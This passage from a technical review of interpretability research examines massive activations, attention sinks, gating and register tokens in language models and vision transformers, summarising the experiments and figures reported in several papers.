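| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | low |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | low |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | low |

The gating dimension is usually different from the dimensions that become massive. In LLaMA 2 7B, a moderately large value in dimension 310 leads to massive values in dimensions 1415 and 2533.

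Sun, Canziani and colleagues derived their formula assuming that SiLU hardly changes its input at these tokens. Mao and colleagues checked this assumption in six models and found that it approximately holds only in LLaMA 2 7B, where the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output is 0.97, compared with 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The derivation by Mao and colleagues allows SiLU to remove some of the entries and still gives a squared output, so the main conclusion does not depend on the assumption.

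The squaring feed-forward block is an efficient way to produce large values, but a network can learn to produce them without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of block. The largest activation was 3,818 with the usual design and 3,369 with an older design without a gate. It still reached 637 in a model with only attention blocks, where the values built up over several layers.

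### Why the first token triggers the block

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of exactly one. For this token, the attention block only multiplies the normalised row by a matrix that is the same in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this calculation moves the first row towards the trigger direction. At later positions, each row also receives information from the preceding tokens, which moves it in other directions.

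The vectors for most words presumably have something in common that the matrix maps to the same direction, since a fixed matrix would not by itself send 32,000 different words in one direction. The exceptions fit this idea, because they are mostly rare characters whose vectors seem to have barely changed from their random starting values during training.

The attention block can treat full stops and line breaks much as it treats the first token. Their initial vectors line up well with the gains of the early normalisation steps, which makes their normalised rows unusually large and leads several heads to attend mostly to the token itself. This helps to explain why LLaMA 2 7B has massive activations at a full stop, but not why only the first full stop in a text has them, because later full stops start from the same vector.

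#### The role of the gain

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* examines the normalisation step just before the feed-forward block. Its main example is Qwen3-4B, which adds no start token, so a constant first token cannot explain why the first row looks the same in different texts. Before layer 7, RMSNorm's outputs for the first token and the other tokens are similar in overall size. In layer 7, the first token's output is much larger, and more of it lies in the dimensions with the largest gains.

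The gain is the same for every token, but it enlarges the first token's row more because that row already has more of its size in the dimensions that the gain enlarges. This would fit well with a single gating dimension if that dimension has a large gain, but neither paper tests the connection.

The paper also reports the effect of removing each part of layer 7 in turn. Without the normalisation step, the first token still had massive activations, but they were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers, then faded. The paper concludes that the block generates and sustains the values and that the normalisation controls their size. But some other part of the network must have produced the values that appeared without the block, which slightly weakens the claim that one layer is responsible.

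### Why the dimensions stay the same

The text affects how strongly the block responds, but the columns of W_down determine which dimensions get large values. Suppose the dominant column has an entry of 0.8 in one dimension, −0.5 in another and about 0.001 in the rest. An input that scales the column by 1,000 produces 800 and −500 in those two dimensions, and one that scales it by 2,000 produces 1,600 and −1,000. The column's largest contributions are in the same two dimensions for every input.

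The residual connection then carries the values through the middle of the network until a late block cancels them. In LLaMA 2 7B, the feed-forward block in layer 31 of 32 adds values of similar size and opposite sign in the same dimensions.

This explains why the activations are stable across inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* tested Qwen3-4B on common-sense questions, mathematics problems, logic problems and passages to continue, with inputs ranging from about ten tokens to more than 1,000. The massive activations always began in layer 7, and after that layer the first token's row pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs.

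Every fine-tuned copy of a model starts with the same W_down, so the large values should stay in the same dimensions unless fine-tuning substantially rewrites the relevant columns. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, two further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, offer some indirect support, since both produce their massive activations in layer 5. The evidence for the Llama 3.1 family is less consistent. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* places the start in layer 6 for the 8B base model and layer 7 for the instruction-tuned one, while Mao and colleagues find it in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-8B, which is also based on Llama 3.1 8B. The two papers use different criteria for when an activation becomes massive, which may explain some of the difference.

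This mechanism is a detailed version of the inheritance explanation. The first position triggers the values, and weights learned in pre-training choose their dimensions.

However, the mechanism may have little to do with the dimensions that Rudman and colleagues found in their fine-tuned models. They measured the last layer, and in the LLaMA and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, late blocks cancel the massive activations completely or almost completely by that point. The first token does acquire large values again in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, but a value that hardly changes from text to text would not make a dimension vary.

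### Do the large values cause the sinks?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that attention sinks result from massive activations, which make the first token's key nearly constant. However, the paper also describes a sink in layer 7, where the attention block runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activations. It attributes this sink to a constant direction that the first token's row had already acquired. If so, the row can attract attention before its values become massive.

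To test the link, Mao and colleagues changed only the first token's value in dimension 894 of LLaMA-3.2-1B, just before the critical block. They did this for ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention the first token received in the next layer. With the normal value of 8.8, the token received 89% of the attention. When they set the value to −7.5 or lower, its share fell to about 46% and the massive activations disappeared.

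So the large values strengthen the sink in this model. The remaining 46% is harder to interpret, because the average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 100%. In a ten-token sentence, the first token would still receive 29% on average if each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it.

Oddly, the first token's share stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5, including values around zero, which are normal for other tokens. Either the sink doesn't need massive activations, or values near zero still produce them, in which case dimension 894 isn't the only trigger. The paper shows the activations only at +25 and −25, so either is possible.

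#### Changing the normalisation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained new 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the normalisation, because experiments on finished models can't show whether a model could have learned to make sinks differently. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to one token in the first half of a 64-token text.

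| Normalisation | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 42.0 | 92 | 10.0 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 61.0 | 153 | 10.0 |

Normalising a block's output limits how much it can add to the hidden state, so no single block can write a value in the thousands. In models with this change, the largest activation was between 86% and 98% smaller than in the standard model, but the attention sinks remained. These models predicted text at least as well as the standard model.

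The last and most informative design passes each entry through a function similar to tanh, which limits that entry without rescaling the rest of the row, so a huge value cannot shrink the other entries to nearly zero as it does under RMSNorm. This model had no massive activations but the most sinks. Its heads still used the first token, so it must have learned another way to make that token's key easy to find.

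Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and attention sinks have different functions. A massive activation affects the whole network because it persists across layers and gives every later block nearly the same input at that token, so it works like an implicit parameter. An attention sink works within one head and changes how much that head adds to the other tokens. The standard transformer design lets a model use massive activations to help produce sinks.

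Sinks also need large enough attention heads. When the researchers reduced the size of each head's queries and keys from 128 numbers to 8, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 4.1%, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 291. They suggest that a small head cannot separate the sink's key well from all the others. The small-head model was also worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 11.3, so some of the change may reflect generally weaker learning.

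### Large values as a response to training

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* proposes instead that attention sinks come first in training and that massive activations develop in response.

Training adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each number in the network changed. Gradients flow backwards along the same attention weights that carry information forwards. For one head, the gradient at the value vector of token s is

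gradient at vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ · gₜ

where aₜₛ is the attention that token t gives to token s, and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. If 1,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the first token and their gradients point the same way, the first token's value vector receives 500 times the gradient at a single output. In several pre-trained models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the paper found that the first token's gradient at the input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

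RMSNorm can reduce this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. It can multiply a gradient by at most its largest gain divided by the RMS of the row. In the LLaMA 2 example, the first token's row had an RMS of 46.4 and an ordinary row about 0.2, so the limit for the first token is about 230 times lower. A model could therefore learn large values because they protect the earlier layers from excessive gradients at the sink.

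The paper tested this by weakening the gradient in another way. It replaced each value vector v with

v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned constant. This leaves long value vectors almost unchanged and shrinks short ones, along with their gradients. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so the change affects them most. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The sinks remained strong, while the first token's row became much shorter.

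Shrinking the value vectors also changes what the model computes, and that change could have shortened the row. The paper's control therefore left the values alone and altered only their gradients. The row again became much shorter, and substantial sinks remained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gradients help create the large values, at least in small models. However, the main measurements are of row length, so they do not show what happened in each dimension.

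Two other results are harder to explain if gradients at sinks drive the large values, because weaker sinks should then usually mean smaller values. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues left short contexts out of the training loss, sinks became much rarer but the largest activation grew tenfold. Turning off weight decay, which normally keeps a network's weights small, cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 33.8% and raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. Gradients may be one of several influences, with weight decay limiting how far the values can grow.

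The gradient account describes how the values develop during training, while *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes how a finished model uses them, so the two need not conflict over whether sinks or massive activations come first. But the normalisation experiments rule out the stronger claim that sinks always depend on massive activations.

### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If a model uses the first token because its attention weights must sum to one, a built-in alternative should make large values unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 in their 2024 paper on massive activations. They gave each head an extra key k′ and value v′ that the model learns in training:

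output = softmax([QKᵀ, Qk′] / √d) · [V; v′]

Every token can now attend to k′ as well as to the text, and attending to it adds a share of the constant v′ to the token's attention output. The model trained with these explicit attention biases performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but developed no massive activations, which supports the view that massive activations act as biases. GPT-2 is small by current standards, but the experiment is an unusually direct test of this view.

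#### Gates

Bondarenko and colleagues had used gates to let BERT's heads switch off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 designs in much larger models. Their main gate is

gated output = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where Y is the output of attention, X is the normalised row of the current token, W is a learned matrix and σ turns each number into one between zero and one.

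The table shows three versions of a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Average largest activation | Attention to first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| On the value vectors | 125 | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| On each head's output | 94 | 4.8 | 5.761 |

The gate on the value vectors reduces the largest activation by 88%, but the first token still receives almost 30% of the attention, so the two phenomena can be separated. One likely reason is that this gate can shrink the first token's value vector. Attending to the token then adds little, and the model no longer needs huge values to erase the rest of that token's row. The other tokens' spare attention still has to go somewhere, because the gate changes each value vector in the same way for every token that attends to it.

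Qiu and colleagues similarly found that when all heads shared the same gate values, activations fell, but the first token kept 30.1% of the attention. They conclude that massive activations are not necessary for attention sinks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues then varied the information available to the gate.

| Gate depends on | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| no gate | 46.0 | 3,818 |
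| current row, separate gate for each head | 6.4 | 186 |
| current row, one gate for all heads | 31.2 | 316 |
| nothing (a learned constant for each head) | 41.3 | 1,884 |
| the token's position | 41.1 | 1,755 |
| the token itself, without context | 31.1 | 1,966 |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 throughout. The gate removed most sinks only when the current context determined whether each head contributed. Gating based only on the current word or its position was not enough. This is strong evidence that sinks serve a function that depends on context, even though the sink token is nearly constant.

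In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained Pythia-410M with and without a gate on the attention output. The gate reduced their measure of massive activations from 320.0 to 67.4. It also cut average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%, and the first token's value gradient from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average.

The gradient account predicts all three changes, since the gate also multiplies the gradients that flow back to the first token. To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues took a gated 1-billion-parameter model, kept its attention weights and incoming gradients fixed, and recalculated the first token's value gradient without the gate. The gradient was much larger in every layer. But because the gate reduces both sinks and gradients, the experiment can't show which reduction made the large values disappear.

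#### Gates that came too late or did little

Adding a gate to an already trained model works less well. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that Qwen3-4B scored 53.6% on MMLU after ordinary fine-tuning and 49.5% after fine-tuning with gated attention added. The original weights had adapted to the attention sink, and fine-tuning may have been too short to reorganise them.

The effect of gates may also depend on scale. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes models with about a million parameters. A gate cut their average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2 but hardly changed the sink. The activations were already small without the gate, and models this small provide little evidence about Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model.

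### Training conditions that produce sinks

Architecture is only part of the explanation. In the same million-parameter experiments, changing the training objective but not the architecture removed almost all of the sink.

Gu and colleagues studied these conditions more broadly in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They found that sinks appear once a model has trained effectively on enough data, and that the loss function and the arrangement of the data affect which position becomes the sink. When they replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters. A start token was therefore not enough to create a sink without that constraint.

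Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise found that well-trained models had more sinks. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 18.6% and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8. Doubling the training data from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens raised the share to 63.3%.

With that longer run, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848 as the sinks became more common, so growth is not inevitable. Bondarenko and colleagues argued that large values keep growing because softmax never reaches zero. One comparison isn't enough to reject their argument, particularly as it concerned BERT.

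### Models with only a few softmax layers

Some recent models use softmax attention in a few layers and linear attention in the rest. Linear attention summarises earlier tokens in a table of fixed size, and its weights don't have to sum to one. If the large values exist to help softmax layers do nothing, they should appear mainly around those layers in these models.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* confirms this. It covers models with five types of linear attention, at two sizes, with one ordinary attention layer in every 12. In at least 99.4% of cases, the main sink token's largest activation peaked immediately before an ordinary attention layer.

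The values fell less between softmax attention layers when those layers were closer together. In one design with 1.3 billion parameters, the intervening layers retained 18.4% of the peak value when every twelfth layer used softmax attention, 26.6% when every sixth did, and 77.8% when every third did. The long plateau in LLaMA 2 may therefore be the extreme case, in which every layer uses softmax attention and removing the values before the end would bring no benefit.

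The researchers also trained models with a single ordinary (softmax) attention layer placed early, in the middle or late in the network. The peak moved with the layer. This is better evidence than the comparison of finished models because only the layer's position changed. It shows that the large values depend on where softmax attention occurs, even though every version received the same kinds of tokens.

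Adding output gates to the ordinary attention layers made the peaks much smaller, but small ones remained throughout training. Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates built in, also show the pattern. In all, the paper reports the pattern in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

These models still depend on the large values after training. Setting the four largest activations to zero at the input to each ordinary attention layer reduced average accuracy by 21.9% to 63.6%, depending on the model. However, the paper tracked whichever dimension was largest in each layer, so its results do not show that the same dimensions have the largest values throughout the network.

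### What a special token needs

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* shows in one experiment that a trained model can depend on large values that a different model would never have developed. In the layers after the massive activations appear, the researchers set some of the first token's entries to zero at the input to attention. They chose the dimensions with the largest normalisation gains and varied how many they zeroed.

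Removing 10% of the dimensions slightly improved Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4% to 64.9%. Removing all of them from the fine-tuned model lowered the score to 37.9%. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model with all of these entries already at zero, it scored 62.2%. This resembles the result for dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT, where removing them after fine-tuning did far more damage than removing them before.

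A first token whose entries are all zero can still serve as an attention sink. Its key is zero, so its attention score is zero for every query. If a head gives the other tokens negative scores, most of the attention goes to the first token, and because that token's value vector is also zero, the head adds almost nothing. A sink needs a key that reliably stands out from the others and a value vector that adds little to the head's output. Large activations followed by RMSNorm provide both, as does an all-zero token.

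This should be easier for a special token than for an ordinary word, because a special token has little content to erase. It could start with a suitable row of moderate size and keep it. In the standard design it often gets massive activations anyway, because the block that produces them responds to the first position whether or not the token there has meaning that needs to be overwritten.

The interventions could also directly test the hypothesis's third claim, but nobody appears to have run such a test. Researchers could pre-train two models that differ only in whether they have gates, fine-tune copies of each on the same set of tasks, and compare the dimensions that stand out. If the same dimensions still recurred across the copies of the gated model, large values at the first token could not be the reason. The comparison should leave out the first token's row. It should also cover the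 middle layers as well as the last, because the standard model's massive activations may be gone by the last layer.

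## Vision transformers and the classification token

Vision transformers allow a more direct test of the hypothesis than language models. Many have a classification token, but their input contains no words, so word frequency and sentence meaning cannot explain where large values occur. In the best-studied models, the largest values are in the same dimensions for every image, but they are not at the classification token.

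### Patches, [CLS] and registers

A vision transformer cuts an image into equal squares, called patches, and turns each one into a row of the hidden state. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 rows. Most models put a classification token, [CLS], in front of them. This token starts as a learned vector and collects information from the patches through attention (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*). Most training methods apply their loss only to its row. Attention runs in both directions, as in BERT, so [CLS] can use the whole image.

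*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) introduced register tokens, which some newer models use in addition to the classification token. Like the classification token, a register starts as a learned vector with no image content, but the model discards its output from the last layer, so the register is used only within the layers.

### The dimensions stay fixed and the patches change

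Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for massive activations in three ViT-L models, each with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The models were CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches.

In the second-to-last layer, CLIP and DINOv2 each had fewer than four massive activations per image, although a CLIP hidden state contains about 263,000 activations. These were in fixed dimensions, but at patches that varied from image to image. MAE had no massive activations, but it did have the large column at dimension 927 mentioned earlier, which resembles dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base. The three models have nearly the same architecture, so the training method probably affects whether a model develops a few large activations or one large column.

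CLIP's massive activations first appear in layer 13, much later than those of LLaMA 2 7B. When Sun and colleagues set the two largest to zero in that layer, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell significantly. Setting them to their averages instead made almost no difference. These activations therefore act as constants in CLIP, as in LLaMA 2.

In LLaMA 2, large activations appear at the same token and in the same dimensions, so it is hard to tell whether the token keeps the dimensions stable. In CLIP and DINOv2, they stay in the same dimensions even though the token changes. Large activations can therefore stay in the same dimensions without a prominent token.

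Some vision models have no classification token. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, examined two such families, PVT and Swin, and found patches with unusually long rows in both. They measured the length of whole rows rather than the size of single activations, so this is weaker evidence than a count of massive activations would be.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report massive activations in networks that aren't transformers. One is a simple network with residual connections that recognizes handwritten digits and has no tokens. They track the sum of the three largest activations, so some of their examples may not meet the usual threshold of 100. Still, if dominant values can develop in a network without tokens, they don't always require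 special tokens.

One proposal is that large activations make a network harder to fool. A neuron typically switches on or off depending on the sign of w · x + b, where x is its input and w and b are learned. A very large entry in x can determine that sign, so that a small change to the image no longer flips the neuron. In a small vision transformer, zeroing the four largest activations lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4% and the share of predictions that survived a deliberate attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations changed each figure by about one percentage point or less.

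#### When [CLS] does have large values

The same paper contains a counterexample, a small vision transformer trained on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) whose massive activations are at [CLS]. This is only one small model, but it shows that a classification token can have massive activations.

Marouani and colleagues found a milder difference between [CLS] and the patches in a DINOv2 ViT-L with a modified attention mechanism that suppresses extreme patches. Some of the model's largest dimensions were large only at [CLS] or only at patches. Near the end of the model, for example, one dimension was large at patches and close to zero at [CLS]. The two token types shared fewer large dimensions in deeper layers.

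The researchers think this helps LayerNorm separate [CLS] from the patches, because its gains have different effects on rows that are large in different dimensions. Just before attention, LayerNorm reduced the similarity between [CLS] and the patches to nearly zero. When the researchers gave [CLS] and the patches separate normalisation parameters, the average segmentation score, which measures how well a model outlines objects, rose from 64.5 to 65.6, while classification accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Special tokens can thus influence which dimensions are large, even in a model without extreme outliers.

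### Large values in the background

Maps of where [CLS] attends in an image are useful for finding objects, but Darcet and colleagues found that in many models these maps had bright spots in empty areas. In DINOv2 ViT-g, the largest version, the spots matched patches with very long rows. Most patch rows had a length between 0 and 100, while 2.37% were longer than 150. The long rows appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training.

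Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with the four around it at the start of the network and found that patches that later became outliers were unusually similar to their neighbours. Many of these outliers were in plain backgrounds. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the test and found that outliers in the same model were about 2.5 times more likely than normal patches to be in such areas.

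This is the opposite of what the claim about central words predicts, if the main object in a photograph corresponds to a sentence's central word. Swin is a partial exception because its long rows cluster in meaningful regions of the image.

When Darcet and colleagues trained models with registers, the outlier vectors with large norms appeared only at the registers, not at the patches. A single register was enough to remove the visible spots. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations at only one of the four registers, register 3, which also received most of the attention from [CLS] in the last layer.

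A special token can reliably carry the large values in a vision model, but that token is the register, whose output goes unused. A plausible reason is that overwriting [CLS] would destroy the summary that the classifier needs, while overwriting a background patch would lose less useful information and overwriting a register would lose none. The first token of LLaMA 2 is similarly expendable. This explanation fits the large models well, but not the small Imagenette model, and no experiment has tested it directly.

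### Image information or a constant

Researchers disagree about what the outlier patches and registers do. Darcet and colleagues argue that a model reuses uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues argue that registers serve as constants, like the massive activations in language models.

The evidence for storage comes from probes, simple classifiers that Darcet and colleagues trained on one token per image from DINOv2 ViT-g. The table shows the probes' accuracy on ImageNet and on two harder tests, telling apart types of aircraft and types of car.

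| Token used (accuracy, %) | ImageNet | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |
| Normal patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| Outlier patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |

In a photo of a car, an outlier patch from the background contains far more information about the type of car than a normal patch does, but less about its own part of the image. A probe identified a normal patch's position 41.7% of the time and an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that images can be classified more accurately from outliers than from normal patches in two smaller models, DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B.

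A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sun and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing every register's row, after every layer, with that row's average over 10,000 training images. The registers then could not carry any information about the current image.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | 81.9 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
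| Registers fixed at their averages | 81.7 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 87.0 |

Accuracy barely changed at any size. In MAE, which has a dummy token that can play the same role, it didn't change at all. This is strong evidence that these models do not need image information in their registers to classify ImageNet photographs. The experiment did not cover other tasks, such as outlining objects, where that information might still be useful.

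It also doesn't settle what outlier patches do in models without registers. In CLIP, Sun and colleagues fixed only the two largest activations in the hidden state. Those two can be constants while the other dimensions of the same rows contain information about the image, so the two sides are partly describing different parts of a row.

Several later results suggest that this information is mostly redundant. When Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers in addition to [CLS] and the average patch, accuracy went from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base-sized DINOv2 and from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large one. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that replacing the outlier patches in CLIP's final layers with nearby normal ones made the model better at matching images and captions. On one benchmark, the top-ranked match was correct 37.5% of the time, up from 35.3%. If the final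 layers still needed information from those patches, performance should have fallen.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) offers a third view, that registers hold high-level meaning while outlier patches hold texture and background structure. The paper used a second AI model to describe the patches that most strongly activated each learned feature. But outlier patches usually show background, so their descriptions would mention background whatever their activations encoded. The proposal also fits poorly with Darcet and colleagues' finding that outlier patches are worse than normal ones for reconstructing the original pixels.

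### Moving the large values to an empty token

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found how the outliers arise and used that knowledge to move them. They mainly studied OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP, where the long rows appear after the feed-forward block in layer 6. Fewer than ten of that block's neurons (the intermediate numbers it computes before writing to the hidden state) were consistently very active at outlier patches.

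They called these register neurons and found them automatically by averaging each neuron's activity at outlier patches over many images. To move the outliers, they did the following for each of the top ten neurons:

1. They found its highest activity at any token in the image.
2. They copied that number to the token where they wanted an outlier.
3. They set the neuron to zero at every other token.

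The chosen patch then became the outlier, and [CLS] attended to it wherever it was in the image. The researchers could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on which neurons are active, not only on how active they are.

The output weights of the register neurons explain why the dimensions stay the same. Several of these neurons have large weights in the same dimensions, including 408 and 579, while random neurons do not, so they write large values into those dimensions whichever token activates them. The feed-forward blocks of LLaMA models work similarly, but the first position usually triggers them.

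#### A register without training

Jiang and colleagues then added one extra token, filled with zeros, to models trained without registers, and moved the outliers into it. The table compares this method with ordinary training for DINOv2 ViT-L.

| DINOv2 ViT-L | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Objects located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 32.2 |
| Four trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
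| One untrained register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 53.8 |

The untrained register provides nearly all the benefit of the trained ones. The remaining difference on ImageNet may be due to chance, because the model with trained registers came from a separate training run. In OpenCLIP, the extra token hardly affected object localization, and Darcet and colleagues found the same with trained registers.

The model still depends on the large values, though the token that holds them can be a patch of sky or an empty row. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the register neurons instead of moving their activity, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%.

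CLIP can misread a photograph if someone writes a misleading word on the object. In another experiment, such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% after the researchers moved the outlier activations onto the patches with the writing. Covering the writing in the image instead reduced the rate to 7.6%. Large activations apparently erase most of what a patch contributes, so it makes sense for them to occur in the background.

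The results also bear on the dispute over whether these tokens serve to store information about the image. A probe on the untrained register reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a probe on an outlier patch. The register started as zeros, so it must have picked up information about the image from other tokens. But its starting values hardly mattered, and spreading the neurons' activity over five registers instead of one barely changed what the registers added to the other tokens. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a register mainly serves to hold large activations. They allow for some further role, because a single token built from the largest values of four trained registers reproduced the registers' effect well but not perfectly (cosine similarity 0.83).

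### Shifting the image by one patch

If a patch's own content made it an outlier, the same patch should remain an outlier when the view changes slightly. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* on three CLIP models with 1,000 images. They cut two overlapping views from each image, the second shifted exactly one patch down and one to the right, so most patches appeared in both views with identical pixels. Only the patches' positions and the strip of image at the edges differed.

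The researchers then compared the attention maps of [CLS] in the two views by measuring the average distance, in patches, that attention would have to move to turn one map into the other. In CLIP ViT-L/14, this distance was 4.4 for attention to outlier patches and 1.3 for attention to the others. The other two models showed a similar gap.

Part of the gap probably comes from the measure. An image has only a few outliers, so if one disappears, a large share of the outlier attention moves a long way. Attention to the other patches is spread over most of the image, so it can't shift as much. A fairer comparison would use equally small groups of normal patches. Still, the published examples show outliers at clearly different places in the two views, so a patch's content alone does not determine whether it becomes an outlier.

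Ro and colleagues, like Darcet and colleagues, interpret the outliers as carriers of global context. The instability shows that a patch's surroundings or position help to determine whether it becomes an outlier, but not that its row stores information about those surroundings. Ro and colleagues also broke the patch rows down into learned features and removed the ones that moved most between views, which are much more active at outliers. A classifier trained on the remaining patch information did not need the removed features, since its accuracy rose slightly in all three models, from 80.8% to 81.3% in ViT-L/14.

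### Two dimensions and the frequency account

Puccetti and colleagues, who linked BERT's outlier dimensions to word frequency, also looked for such dimensions in a base-sized vision transformer from Google. They selected dimensions 187 and 759 by the size of their parameters across layers, much as they had for BERT. They then disabled the dimensions and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 categories.

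| Dimensions disabled | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 92.5 |
| 759 | 98.6 | 92.3 |
| 187 | 98.6 | 90.5 |
| Two random dimensions | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| 187 and 759 | 98.5 | 84.9 |

On CIFAR-100, disabling both dimensions doubles the error rate, from 7.5% to 15.1%. As in BERT, the combined increase (7.6 points) is much larger than the sum of the separate ones (2.2 points). The error rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changes. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is an easier task, and its ten categories may be far enough apart for the model to classify images accurately without the two dimensions. The effect in the vision transformer is smaller than in BERT-base.

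Like the BERT ablations, this ablation covered every token, so it cannot separate the effect of [CLS] from that of the patches. The researchers also chose the outliers by their parameters, so these may be a different kind of outlier from the massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2.

The result shows that word frequency can't be the only cause of damaging outlier dimensions, because a vision transformer has no vocabulary and two random patches of a photograph are almost never identical. This is hard to reconcile with Puccetti and colleagues' conclusion that outliers come from the very uneven frequencies of tokens in text, not from the transformer architecture itself.

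A broader version of the account might still hold. Plain patches of sky or wall are common in photographs and resemble one another, so they could hold large values as "the" and full stops do in text. The background outliers in DINOv2 fit this idea. But a patch with the same pixels is equally common in both of Ro and colleagues' views, and it can be an outlier in one and not in the other. Being common may make a patch a suitable place for large values, but it cannot determine which patch gets them.
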